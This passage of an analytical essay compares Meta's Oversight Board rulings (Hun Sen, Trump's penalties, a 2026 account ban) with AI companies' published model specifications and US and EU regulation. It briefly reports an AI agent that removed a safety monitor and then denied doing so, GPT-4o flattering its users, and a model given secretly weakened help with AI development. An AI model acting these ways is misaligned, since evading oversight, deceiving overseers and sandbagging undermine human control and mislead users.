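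Meta also cited human rights research that had found its platforms essential to free information in Cambodia, and quoted earlier Board decisions on the importance of social media where governments suppress speech. Most of this concerns citizens' access to Facebook, which suspending the prime minister's account would not have taken away. A suspension would have made it harder for people to hear from him directly, but his government controlled most of the country's media, so he had plenty of other ways to reach them.

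Meta's other reason was that it had applied the Crisis Policy Protocol and concluded that Cambodia did not meet the "entry criteria" for a crisis when Hun Sen gave the speech. These criteria included the level of unrest and violence, state restrictions on the media, and any significant reduction in human rights compared with "baseline conditions in the country". A comparison with the baseline can detect a coup or a sudden crackdown, but it works poorly where repression has been severe for years, because that repression is already part of the baseline.

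The published protocol for public figures refers to ongoing violence or civil unrest and does not mention a crisis designation, so a reader would reasonably assume that violence or unrest decides whether it applies. In Hun Sen's case, Meta decided whether it applied by using criteria from an internal document that it had declined to publish as a policy. This partly answered the Board's question, asked seven months earlier, about how the two protocols were connected, but users learned of the answer only after Meta had applied it. Meta may well have interpreted "ongoing" correctly, but outsiders could not tell whether it would have used the same criteria against a leader it wanted to suspend.

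Some critics objected to this lack of clarity. In the International Commission of Jurists' *Optics and Opacity*, a writer from a human rights organization that had submitted a comment to the Board admitted to being confused by Meta's response. Meta had said that suspending the accounts "outside our regular enforcement framework" would be inconsistent with its policies, including the protocol, but the protocol exists to allow suspensions that the regular framework does not.

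By then, the suspension would have come too late for the July election. Around the time of the Board's decision, Hun Sen had announced that he was leaving Facebook (Global Voices, *Cambodian prime minister quits Facebook after Oversight Board review*, 2023) and encouraged his followers to move to TikTok or Telegram. He stepped down as prime minister in August after some 38 years (VOA Khmer, *Meta’s Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as ‘Failure’ to Deter Violence*). Cambodia's government said Meta could continue to operate in the country but barred the Board's 22 members from visiting.

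Meta said it had applied "appropriate account-level penalties" to Hun Sen for the video, but didn't say what they were. It also refused to promise to announce every action against a head of state's account, citing privacy and security, and said it would decide case by case. This weakens one of the better arguments for the 2021 rule, because the public can't check whether Meta applies the rule to people other than Trump unless Meta reports when it does.

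### Lifting the special penalties

The special penalties on Trump had no end date. The protocol said that a public figure who regained access "will be subject to heightened penalties", but did not specify how long they would last or what the person would have to do to return to the ordinary system. The penalties were a much lighter burden than a suspension, because Trump could post freely as long as he broke no rules. But after replacing his indefinite suspension with a fixed one, Meta had again imposed an indefinite measure.

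Meta ended the penalties on July 12, 2024, days before the Republican convention. It said Americans should be able to hear from the nominees for president "on the same basis". In a statement quoted by The Hill, it also said that the penalties had been a response to "extreme and extraordinary circumstances" and that it had not had to use them. All presidential candidates would remain subject to the Community Standards.

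None of these reasons is very strong. The penalties did not keep anyone from hearing Trump, since they would have taken effect only if he broke the rules again. They were meant to treat him differently from other users because of what he had posted in January 2021, and his nomination did not change that. The nomination did make the consequences of enforcing them more serious, because a violation in September might have required Meta to suspend a major party's nominee until after the election. That would have seriously interfered with the election, and Meta had a legitimate reason to avoid it. But the original definition of a public figure included candidates, so Meta had foreseen that the protocol might apply to one.

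Meta never used the penalties, which is also open to several interpretations. Trump may no longer have been a risk, or the penalties may have made him careful. He may also have posted less on Facebook than before because he had his own platform by then.

On the same day, Meta added a section called "Periodic Review" to the protocol. Meta would now periodically review whether the heightened penalties on accounts under the protocol were still appropriate, weighing political expression against serious risks to other human rights. This partly fixed the omission, because a returning public figure could now read that the penalties might end. But Meta did not say how often it would review accounts or what evidence would count on either side. It added the section so that users could hear from political candidates, and applied it that day to Trump, who was a candidate.

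As in June 2021, Meta published a general rule together with its outcome for Trump. The earlier rule made his penalty longer than the usual maximum, while the later one removed a penalty, so no one could complain that it treated him unfairly. The people the penalties were supposed to protect might have had a complaint, but they had no say. Users cannot appeal such a change to the Board, and Meta did not refer it.

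The written rule restrained Meta to a degree. Lifting the penalties without changing the text would have broken a published commitment, so Meta had to amend the protocol, with a date and an explanation that others could criticize. That is more than users got in January 2021. But Meta could make the amendment without anyone's agreement, and it took effect at once, so in this respect the protocol worked more like an announcement of current policy than like a law.

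### The settlement

Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube's owner Google in July 2021, arguing that they had violated his First Amendment rights. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so he claimed that the companies had acted under pressure from Democratic politicians. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case against Twitter in May 2022, which suggested that the similar claim against Facebook was weak.

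On January 29, 2025, nine days after Trump began his second term, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had agreed to pay $25 million to settle the lawsuit. About $22 million would go to a fund for Trump's presidential library, and the rest to legal fees and the other plaintiffs. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

The settlement therefore did not establish whether the suspension was lawful, and it did not address the Board's objection that the penalty was missing from Facebook's rules. The Board had upheld the decision to suspend Trump, and that finding still stands. The Board's ruling cost Facebook no money, but once Trump was president, the company paid $25 million to settle the kind of lawsuit that had failed against another company. Meta may have settled for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding legal costs and the risk of an unfavorable ruling. Trump's power over the company's business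 probably played a part, although the terms of the settlement don't prove that it did.

### New content rules in January 2025

By then, Meta had also changed many of the rules on what users may post. On January 7, 2025, the company announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. It would also stop using automated systems to look for less serious violations and would instead wait for users to report them. It loosened its hate speech rules, which it renamed "Hateful Conduct", to allow more speech on immigration and gender. Users could now, for example, describe gay and transgender people as mentally ill.

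Meta presented the changes as a return to free expression and argued that its systems had been removing too many harmless posts, a criticism the Board had often made itself. The Board initially welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. But in a group of decisions on April 23, 2025, it objected to both the substance of the new rules and how Meta had made them. It said Meta had announced the changes hastily, in a departure from its regular procedure, and had not told the public what human rights review, if any, it had carried out first.

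Meta's regular procedure is the Policy Forum, where it had approved the crisis protocol in 2022. It did original research and consulted 50 outside experts on that protocol, then spent several more months preparing to use it. Another forum that year, on whether to allow posts about the traditional and religious use of drugs, followed surveys in 13 countries and talks with more than 30 outside groups and experts. The January 2025 changes affected far more people than either of these and, as far as the public could tell, involved much less preparation. No rule required Meta to use the forum, so it could skip it without violating anything the Board could enforce.

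This is the main weakness in using a company's own rules as a substitute for law. The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post under its existing rules, and it can find that a rule falls short of human rights standards. But if Meta rewrites a rule, the Board can only recommend a different one. A legislature can also change its laws, but it normally has to debate them in public and win a vote, and courts can sometimes strike them down. A rule binds Meta only until the company decides to replace it. The rule still has some value, because Meta has to make its changes where people can see them.

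In its April decisions, the Board worked within these limits. In two of them, it upheld Meta's choice to leave up videos criticizing transgender people's use of women's bathrooms and participation in women's sports, but recommended that the company remove the word "transgenderism" from its new policy. In another, about anti-immigrant riots in Britain in summer 2024, it ordered Meta to remove three posts and faulted the company for being too slow to use its crisis measures. The Crisis Policy Protocol has remained in use since, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a running table with entries from as late as June 2026, includes a request to add a way to quickly find dangerous misinformation during a crisis.

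The Board also asked Meta to assess how the January changes might harm human rights, to update the Board every six months and to report publicly. A company would ordinarily make such an assessment before changing its rules, when the findings could still affect them.

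## The account-ban case of June 2026

Five years after the Trump ruling, users still could not appeal to the Board when they lost an account. In January 2026, the Board took up a permanent ban for the first time, after Meta referred one. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on June 4, upheld the ban but criticized much of the process around it.

### The account and the threats

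The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. The Board did not name the user or his country, and it left out other details to avoid worsening the harassment of a journalist he had threatened. Meta referred five of his posts. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), they appeared between December 2024 and July 2025.

Two of the posts showed the journalist's face with a bullseye over it. One also compared the country's political elites to autocrats, while the other contained nothing intelligible except the threat. A third post used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The other two were not about her. One directed an anti-gay slur at politicians. The other showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transportation, alleged that they belonged to a religious minority, and called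 for their deportation. The user claimed this had happened in his own country, which the Board found to be false.

Meta acted on the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. They passed her complaints to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed the post with the sexual slur and gave the account a strike. The second time, it identified the bullseye posts as threats and permanently disabled the account, along with others linked to the same user. The journalist told the Oversight Board that the user had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. The Board received no statement from him, so its version of events rests on what she and Meta told it.

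The account had nearly reached the number of strikes that leads to automatic disabling when Meta banned it. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days.

### Strikes and "egregious" violations

Meta can disable an account in two ways. One is the strikes system, in which penalties build up until Meta disables the account. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company doesn't count strikes for most content more than 90 days old, or for more severe violations more than four years old. Meta counts ordinary and severe strikes separately and has a threshold for each, but does not state either threshold on its pages about penalties. Meta's *Disabling accounts* warns only that after five strikes "we may remove your account", depending on how severe and frequent the violations are.

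Meta can also disable an account after a single violation if it considers the violation "egregious". Meta used this route, which the Board calls "one and done", in this case. Meta's *Account Integrity* Community Standard provides for disabling accounts over "egregious harms", including those that Meta reports to the police because someone is in imminent danger. The standard on violence and incitement includes a similar warning about content that creates a genuine risk of physical harm. So a user could read in advance that he might lose his account for making a credible threat to kill someone.

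He could not have learned from Meta's published rules how it would decide. Meta told the Oversight Board that it assesses these cases individually, based on factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", so that it can stay flexible and act quickly. It also said that one violation involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation can be enough for a ban. Meta's page on disabling accounts gives child sexual exploitation as its only example of a single post that can get an account disabled, and neither that page nor the Account Integrity standard mentions drugs.

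The vocabulary is confusing too. In the Account Integrity standard, a "severe" safety risk leads to an immediate ban, but in the strikes system a "severe" violation may only bring the user closer to one. Soon after the decision, Michael McConnell, still a member of the Board, wrote in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board had found the difference between "severe" and "egregious" unclear and often contradictory. In 2023, when Meta made its penalties for minor violations more lenient, the Board had already asked for more transparency about severe strikes.

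Facebook promised in 2021 to publish its strikes system, and it did, but by 2026 the published pages were inconsistent. One said that a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and another said ten. The lower figure may be left over from before the 2023 reform. Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023) said that the company wanted to stop restricting people so quickly over a small number of minor violations.

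### Facebook and Instagram

Meta counts strikes on both Facebook and Instagram, but the penalties differ. According to Meta, a Facebook user loses access to specific features, such as posting in groups, for the second to sixth strikes. The seventh strike stops the user from posting or commenting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and any later ones for 30 days.

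Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It can drop an account from recommendations or stop the user from broadcasting live for a set time, and the next penalty is a permanent ban. Meta had not published all of these restrictions. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the main temporary penalty has no effect on many people.

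The ten earlier restrictions all barred the user from live video, but the violations Meta referred to the Oversight Board were ordinary posts, which he could still publish throughout. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period instead. Meta can evidently do this, since it kept Trump from posting on Instagram for two years.

### Why the ban stood

The Board read the bullseye posts as credible threats to shoot the journalist and as encouragement for others to do so. In earlier political cases, including one about an Iranian protest slogan, it had protected threats that were only figurative, but it saw no sign that these were. It found that Meta's rule on threats was clear enough for these posts, that protecting the journalist's life was a legitimate aim, and that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to achieve it.

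The last of these findings is the least well supported. The Board reasoned that the user's many strikes showed he did not respond to "warnings or escalating sanctions". But the sanctions had only affected live video, and Meta dealt with several of the violations only during the review that ended in the ban. Meta had not tried suspending him from posting, so it is hard to know whether that would have worked. The Board's main reasons, the severity of the threats and the need to deter others, were stronger, and it described his record as relevant but not decisive.

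Douek pointed out in 2021 that the Board had not said whether a permanent ban could be proportionate. The Board has now said that it can be, at least for credible death threats. It also warned against reading the decision as a "blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans accounts, and devoted a good part of the text to criticism.

Meta's delay left the journalist exposed for a long time, and a woman without friends at the company would have had no recourse. In the Board's view, the delay was also unfair to the user, because earlier penalties might have led him to change his behavior. The Board also found Meta's factors for "egregious" cases "extremely broad and open-ended". Two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts, and the lack of guidance may be why Meta missed the threats. The Board asked Meta to write more detailed criteria and share information about them publicly. It wanted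 the criteria to leave room for context, because a rigid checklist could make reviewers overlook a threat that took an unexpected form.

### The comparison with 2021

In both cases, the company responded to a severe violation with a penalty outside its usual scale and then referred the case to the Board.

| | Trump, 2021 | Instagram user, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | Praise for rioters during the attack on the Capitol | Visual threats to shoot a journalist |
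| Departure from the scale | Open-ended extension of a 24-hour block | Ban before the account reached the strike threshold |
| Published basis for the penalty | None for a suspension without an end date | Disabling after one egregious violation |
| The Board's questions | Facebook declined seven of 46 and partly answered two | Meta answered all of them |
| Outcome | Suspension upheld, indefinite length rejected | Ban upheld |

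The Oversight Board's decision cites the Trump ruling twice, but not about penalties. It cites the ruling, along with Hun Sen's case, to show that newsworthiness does not excuse threats, even from politicians. Some members also refer to it when they ask whether the design of Meta's platforms rewards provocation. The decision does not mention Trump's indefinite suspension, so readers have to compare the two texts to work out why the Board upheld one penalty but not the other.

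The main reason is that Meta had a published penalty to apply. In 2021 Facebook chose not to use the permanent ban in its terms and invented a milder penalty. In 2026 Meta bypassed its strikes system but followed another route described in its policies, and the Board found a "clear basis" there for Meta's action. Unlike the indefinite suspension, a permanent ban also needs no criteria for ending it.

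Still, the cases are more alike than their outcomes suggest, because the factors Meta described hardly limit the people who apply them. Unclear standards for imposing the penalty were one of the Board's grounds for rejecting it in 2021, but in 2026 the Board treated them as a general concern about Meta's system and let the ban stand. The best defense of this is that the Board looked at the facts, as it had with the vague rule on praise in Trump's case. A bullseye on a journalist's face is egregious on any sensible reading. Someone Meta banned for a more doubtful violation would have a much better argument, but the Board has not yet decided such a case.

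The decision also bears out the worry that the 2021 ruling favors harsh published penalties over milder unwritten ones. The Board's solution is for Meta to publish more penalties. It suggested a long, fixed-term suspension for egregious violations with mitigating factors, modeled on the suspensions for public figures during unrest. Everyone else still faces a gap between 30 days and a permanent ban.

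### The Board's principles and Meta's response

The January announcement, on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, had presented the case as an opportunity to make recommendations. In the end the Board made no formal ones, because the case was a pilot. It set out principles for social media companies in general:

- Companies should explain which violations lead to gradual penalties and which can end an account at once. They should publish the strike thresholds, including the one for a ban, and the factors their staff consider.
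- They should promptly tell users, in a language they understand, which rule they broke, what the sanction is and how to appeal. A dashboard should show users their violations, their account's status and any pending appeals, and banned users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal.
- They should disclose whether automation played a part in the review or the penalty, and whether a government had asked for either.
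- Users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal. Companies should not simply run the case through the same automated process again, and should give priority to human review in borderline cases.
- Companies should report how many accounts they disable under each route, and should share information with one another about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

The Board received more than 750 comments that met its terms, many from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material they had never posted. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called many of these reports anecdotal, and people who write to it are not a representative sample. But most of the reports seem to concern the "one and done" route, where a person loses the whole account because of one mistake. SMEX, a digital rights organization that had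 submitted a comment, noted that European Union law already requires platforms to give reasons for every decision against an account.

Meta welcomed the decision and promised to publish "initial responses" after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. It does not seem to have published any by early December. Meta has to respond to the Board's formal recommendations within 60 days, but it apparently has no such deadline for principles. The pages that listed five and ten strikes still conflicted over the summer. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* doubted for similar reasons that much would change.

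McConnell gave Meta more credit than most other platforms. Earlier in 2026, the company had launched an AI support assistant that helps users find out why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. The Board wanted the assistant's answers to match the written policies, which will be difficult while the policies contradict each other. McConnell acknowledged that the Board still had no mandate to accept users' appeals against bans, although Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* listed the pilot under "account appealability".

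Meta continued to make mistakes with prominent accounts. In October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for wrongly removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections. They could not understand why Meta had left the account out of cross-check, which might have caught the error.

On December 2, the Board announced a second case on a permanent ban. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) labels it a user appeal, but Meta referred it, and the user never appealed. The Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a 20th-century Romanian fascist organization. It had no other content. Meta said that if the user had shared the picture as a post, it would have removed only the picture, but that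 as a profile picture it showed the account's purpose. One of the published grounds for a ban is behavior that indicates "a clear violating purpose", and the Board may now have to decide whether such broad wording is enough to justify a ban in a case without death threats.

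## What AI developers' published specifications commit them to

Unlike Facebook's Community Standards, which Facebook wrote for its users, an AI company's model specification is about its own product, so most of the text concerns how the model should behave and relatively little concerns what the company will or won't do. Two of the most detailed specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

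### Rules for the model

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The October revision groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend (which OpenAI treats as the foundation), minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care. Many of the practical rules depend on the "chain of command", which ranks instructions by source.

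The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts rules and instructions into five ranks. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks, and no message in a conversation can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI but may vary with the product or the user's age. Below them are instructions from businesses that build applications on OpenAI's models, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which are defaults the model may drop based on context alone.

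OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. A user's request to be roasted outranks a default against abuse, but a safety rule outranks a request for help making a bomb. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

The Spec also contains sample answers, usually a good one and a bad one to the same request. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new samples cover cases with obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult ones. An earlier critique, *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, made the same complaint about a previous version. Anyone trying to show that a borderline answer departs from the Spec therefore has less guidance than the document's length suggests.

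Anthropic relies more on explanation. When it announced the constitution, it said the document explains in detail which values it wants Claude to have and why, and how Claude can help people while remaining safe, ethical and compliant with the company's guidelines. Anthropic notes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wrote the text mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, whereas OpenAI considers people the Spec's main audience. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A description of character may be a better guide to how a model will handle an unforeseen case, but it contains fewer statements that a particular answer could clearly violate.

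### Promises about the company

Most of OpenAI's promises about its own conduct are in the Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026. Some apply wherever OpenAI deploys its models, such as the promise not to let them be used for mass surveillance or to undermine participation in civic life.

Other promises apply only to products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The most relevant is that people should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behavior and the reasons for them. OpenAI says it will do this mainly through the Spec. It also promises "further transparency" when it adapts a model's behavior in other significant ways, such as through system messages (instructions OpenAI adds to a conversation, usually out of the user's sight) or because of local laws. This applies especially to changes that could affect fundamental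 human rights.

This is close to a promise of notice, but OpenAI doesn't define "significant" or say whether users will learn of a change before it takes effect. OpenAI could arguably keep the promise by listing the change in its release notes weeks after it took effect.

OpenAI was more definite about two kinds of change. It pledged never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also said it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on the product that doesn't benefit the user. Someone with access to OpenAI's system messages and training records, which ordinary users don't have, could check whether it had kept these promises.

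Anthropic promises to be open about the ways Claude's behavior "comes apart from our intentions", for example in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This promise covers cases where training went wrong. If Anthropic deliberately changed what it wanted Claude to do, and Claude's behavior matched the new intentions, the promise would not apply. In the constitution, Anthropic also makes several promises to Claude, such as to explain its reasoning instead of only giving orders.

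### Whether the company can override its own text

At OpenAI, root rules can come only from the Spec and the policies it contains, so the company cannot override them with a system message. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), root rules and system messages had equal authority until September 2025, when OpenAI moved the root rules to a higher level of their own.

Below that level, OpenAI has much more freedom. It can create or change a system rule through a system message, and neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override that rule. Those businesses may not know that a system message exists. OpenAI also allows system rules to come from "detailed policies", which it does not promise to publish.

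OpenAI limits this freedom in its consumer products. Customizing a model or adapting it to a country should never override anything in the Spec above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. If a government required chatbots to avoid certain political subjects, OpenAI could obey without departing from the Spec, though it would still owe users "further transparency" if the change was significant.

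Retraining is harder to limit with a ranking of instructions, because it changes the model that receives them. OpenAI's main commitment on retraining is its statement that the public Spec is "fully consistent" with the behavior the company intends. That statement would be false if OpenAI secretly trained a model to break a rule in the Spec, but it might still be true if the secret training only changed the model's behavior on a subject the Spec does not cover.

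The October 2026 version also includes a section, which Mowshowitz welcomed, on supporting human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down the model. This is a sensible safety measure, but it means the model is not supposed to obstruct OpenAI's changes to it. Anthropic also wants Claude to accept correction, but wants it to refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical. Neither arrangement gives users control over how the company changes its model.

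Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company describes this consistency as an aim, and no outside body decides whether it has been achieved, though a strict reading would require Anthropic to amend the constitution before issuing a contrary instruction or doing contrary training. The constitution covers Anthropic's main production models but not necessarily models it uses internally or makes available for special purposes.

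### Guidance that users cannot read

OpenAI acknowledges that the public version of its Model Spec may not include every detail. In March 2026, it added that the Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction and describes only the model, not the whole product, which also includes layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement. A company can therefore change what users experience without changing the model or the Spec, for example by filtering answers or sending a conversation to a different model.

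OpenAI disclosed one such practice in its October 2025 release notes. It was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models it considered better at handling them. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but users who didn't know about the practice had little reason to ask.

Anthropic likewise gives Claude more specific guidelines than those in the constitution. The constitution mentions these guidelines and takes precedence over them, but does not reproduce them. Companies have good reasons to keep some guidance private. For example, a precise list of the chemistry questions a model will refuse would help people rephrase their requests to get around it. Facebook gave a similar reason for not publishing its strike thresholds. But readers who can't see the detailed guidance have only the company's word that it is consistent with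 the public text.

Other companies have published different kinds of documents. xAI began posting the system prompts for its Grok chatbot on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to one of them. A system prompt is more exact than a specification because it contains the instructions themselves, but it reveals little about training. Google's published policy guidelines for its Gemini app are short and list kinds of output the app should avoid. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta had an internal document of more than 200 pages setting out what its chatbots could say. Users had been unable to read it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft published a rulebook for its AI in September 2026.

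### How the companies record changes

OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec and a changelog. Its release notes describe updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October 2026 revision came ten weeks after the August update. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post about every update, so anyone who wants to follow the changes has to check the Spec's site or GitHub. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line within days.

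The release notes also cover many behavior changes that have little to do with the Spec, such as a January 2026 change to the default personality in ChatGPT's system prompt. The notes are useful but informal. For instance, an entry dated February 4, 2026, covers reductions in a model's thinking time going back to January 10, one of which was unintended.

Anthropic says it expects to revise its constitution and will keep a current version on its website. Each company can change its text without anyone else's consent, as Meta can with its policies.

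| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest authority | Root rules, which OpenAI writes | The constitution, which Anthropic writes |
| Ways for the company to override the text | System messages can override rules below root level; changing a root rule requires revising the Spec | Anthropic can revise the constitution; it aims to keep other guidance consistent with it |
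| Unpublished guidance | OpenAI leaves out some details and internal policy distinctions | Anthropic uses more specific guidelines that rank below the constitution |
| Record of changes | Dated versions and a changelog | Current version on Anthropic's website |
| Notice to users | "Further transparency" about significant adaptations in consumer products | Openness about gaps between behavior and intentions |
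| Goal or promise | A training target, with some public commitments | A vision that guides training, with some commitments |

The last row needs explanation. OpenAI says the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today" and usually writes it to describe behavior up to three months ahead. When it published the October 2026 version, it again acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the text. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. A model's answer that departs from either document therefore doesn't show that the company has broken a promise. The company would break one if it gave the model a hidden instruction it had pledged not to use, or claimed an intention it did not have.

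### Failures, revisions and unpublished changes

OpenAI gives several reasons why a model may fail to behave as its developer intended. Training may lag behind an update to the Model Spec, or may accidentally teach the wrong behavior. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, that help it measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

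Such failures can be serious. In October 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. No one at OpenAI had decided that the agent should do this, whereas Facebook's executives chose to suspend Trump indefinitely.

A developer may also revise its specification openly. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should, for example, refuse to help a teenager conceal self-harm. In October 2026, it weakened a rule from September 2025 that a model acting on someone's behalf should minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. OpenAI moved the rule from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, but he could find it in the changelog and criticize it. Meta also changed its content rules openly in January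 2025, though the Board thought it had done so too hastily.

The AI equivalent of Facebook's indefinite suspension would be a deliberate change to a deployed model's behavior that no published text provides for, rather than a training failure or an open revision. Users may struggle to identify such a change because they see only the model's answers. If a chatbot starts avoiding questions about an election, the cause might be a flaw in training, an instruction in a system message or a detailed policy the company has never published. OpenAI argues that publishing a target for its models' behavior helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". This is true of behavior the Spec addresses, but on other subjects users depend on the company to tell them.

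A company can also make a change without publishing it and revise its rules to match later. When OpenAI discovers that training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it may correct either the behavior or the Spec. Correcting the Spec makes sense if the text was badly written, but a company could also do this to write a rule for something it had already done, as Facebook did in June 2021. OpenAI says that published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit", but this would be a weak constraint if the company could publish the rule after making the change.

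Some unpublished changes are too minor to deserve this kind of scrutiny. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted a model to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". The October version of the Spec dropped most of its guidance on style, so OpenAI can now make many such changes without editing it. Few people would want a formal rule for each one. OpenAI's own standard, that a change is significant or affects people's fundamental rights, is a reasonable threshold, although the company decides which changes meet it.

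It is also unclear how specific a published basis has to be. OpenAI openly reserves the power to add system messages, and it could cite that power to justify almost any hidden instruction, much as Facebook could have cited the suspension clause in its Terms of Service.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes what a model "is designed to optimise for", and to give it to regulators on request. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. The report must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and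 its system prompt.

That is close to a definition of a model specification, but the report goes to a regulator. The code does not require a company to publish the specification in full or to tell users when it changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code may help a regulator discover differences between a company's private instructions and its public text, which outsiders usually cannot detect.

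On July 1, 2026, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use its existing consumer protection authority over unfair or deceptive practices against companies that distort a system's outputs toward undisclosed objectives. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the statement's central claim that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at "truthful and accurate outputs". A company that steers its system away from what users want or expect is therefore likely to deceive them unless it adequately discloses this.

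The proposal also has a political purpose. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) cited a December 2025 executive order by President Trump on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The agency gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a law that appears to force companies to advance a state's ideological aims, and argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

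According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful disclosures can shape what users expect, but they have to be prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression from marketing or product design. A long specification on a separate website, which few customers will open, probably would not meet that standard by itself, though a short notice in the chat window saying that the company steers answers on certain subjects might. Such a notice could satisfy the FTC without limiting the company's discretion at all, whereas the Board's legality requirement is also supposed to limit the people who make the decisions.

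In a comment on the proposal, the digital rights organization EFF (2026) objected that there is no "unaltered" version of a model for a company to return to, because developers make subjective choices at every stage. It also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment and is vague enough that officials could use it to improperly pressure AI companies. The first objection is strong against a test of neutrality or accuracy, but weaker against a narrower test of whether a company did what it publicly said it would, because the published text then serves as the baseline.

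The FTC can already apply that narrower test. It has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deception, and it could bring a similar case against an AI company that knowingly departed from its specification. A firm pledge, such as OpenAI's promise about objectivity and system messages, would be easier to enforce than a statement about aims. Companies therefore have a legal reason to state aims and promise as little as possible.

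The proposed statement would add little legal force of its own, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026). The FTC accepted public comments until July 31 and does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December.

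## Changes to AI models that no published text provided for

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies changed deployed models several times in ways that few users could have expected from anything the companies had published. Executives chose some of these changes. Others came from an employee acting alone, or from training that had effects nobody wanted. These are some of the better-documented cases:

| Date | What changed | Cause | How long it lasted |
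| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Grok ignored some sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee, according to xAI | Briefly |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o flattered its users | A training update with unintended effects | About four days |
| May 2025 | Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated answers | Someone who bypassed xAI's review | Several hours |
| 2025 | Long Claude conversations contained hidden reminders | Anthropic's policy | Into 2026, according to users |
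| September 2025 | ChatGPT switched models in sensitive conversations | OpenAI's policy | OpenAI kept it |
| Early 2026 | Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive | Faulty software updates by Anthropic | About two months |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 gave secretly weakened help with AI development | Anthropic's policy | About two days |
| June 2026 | Everyone lost access to Fable 5 | A US government order | 19 days |

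### The edits to Grok's prompt

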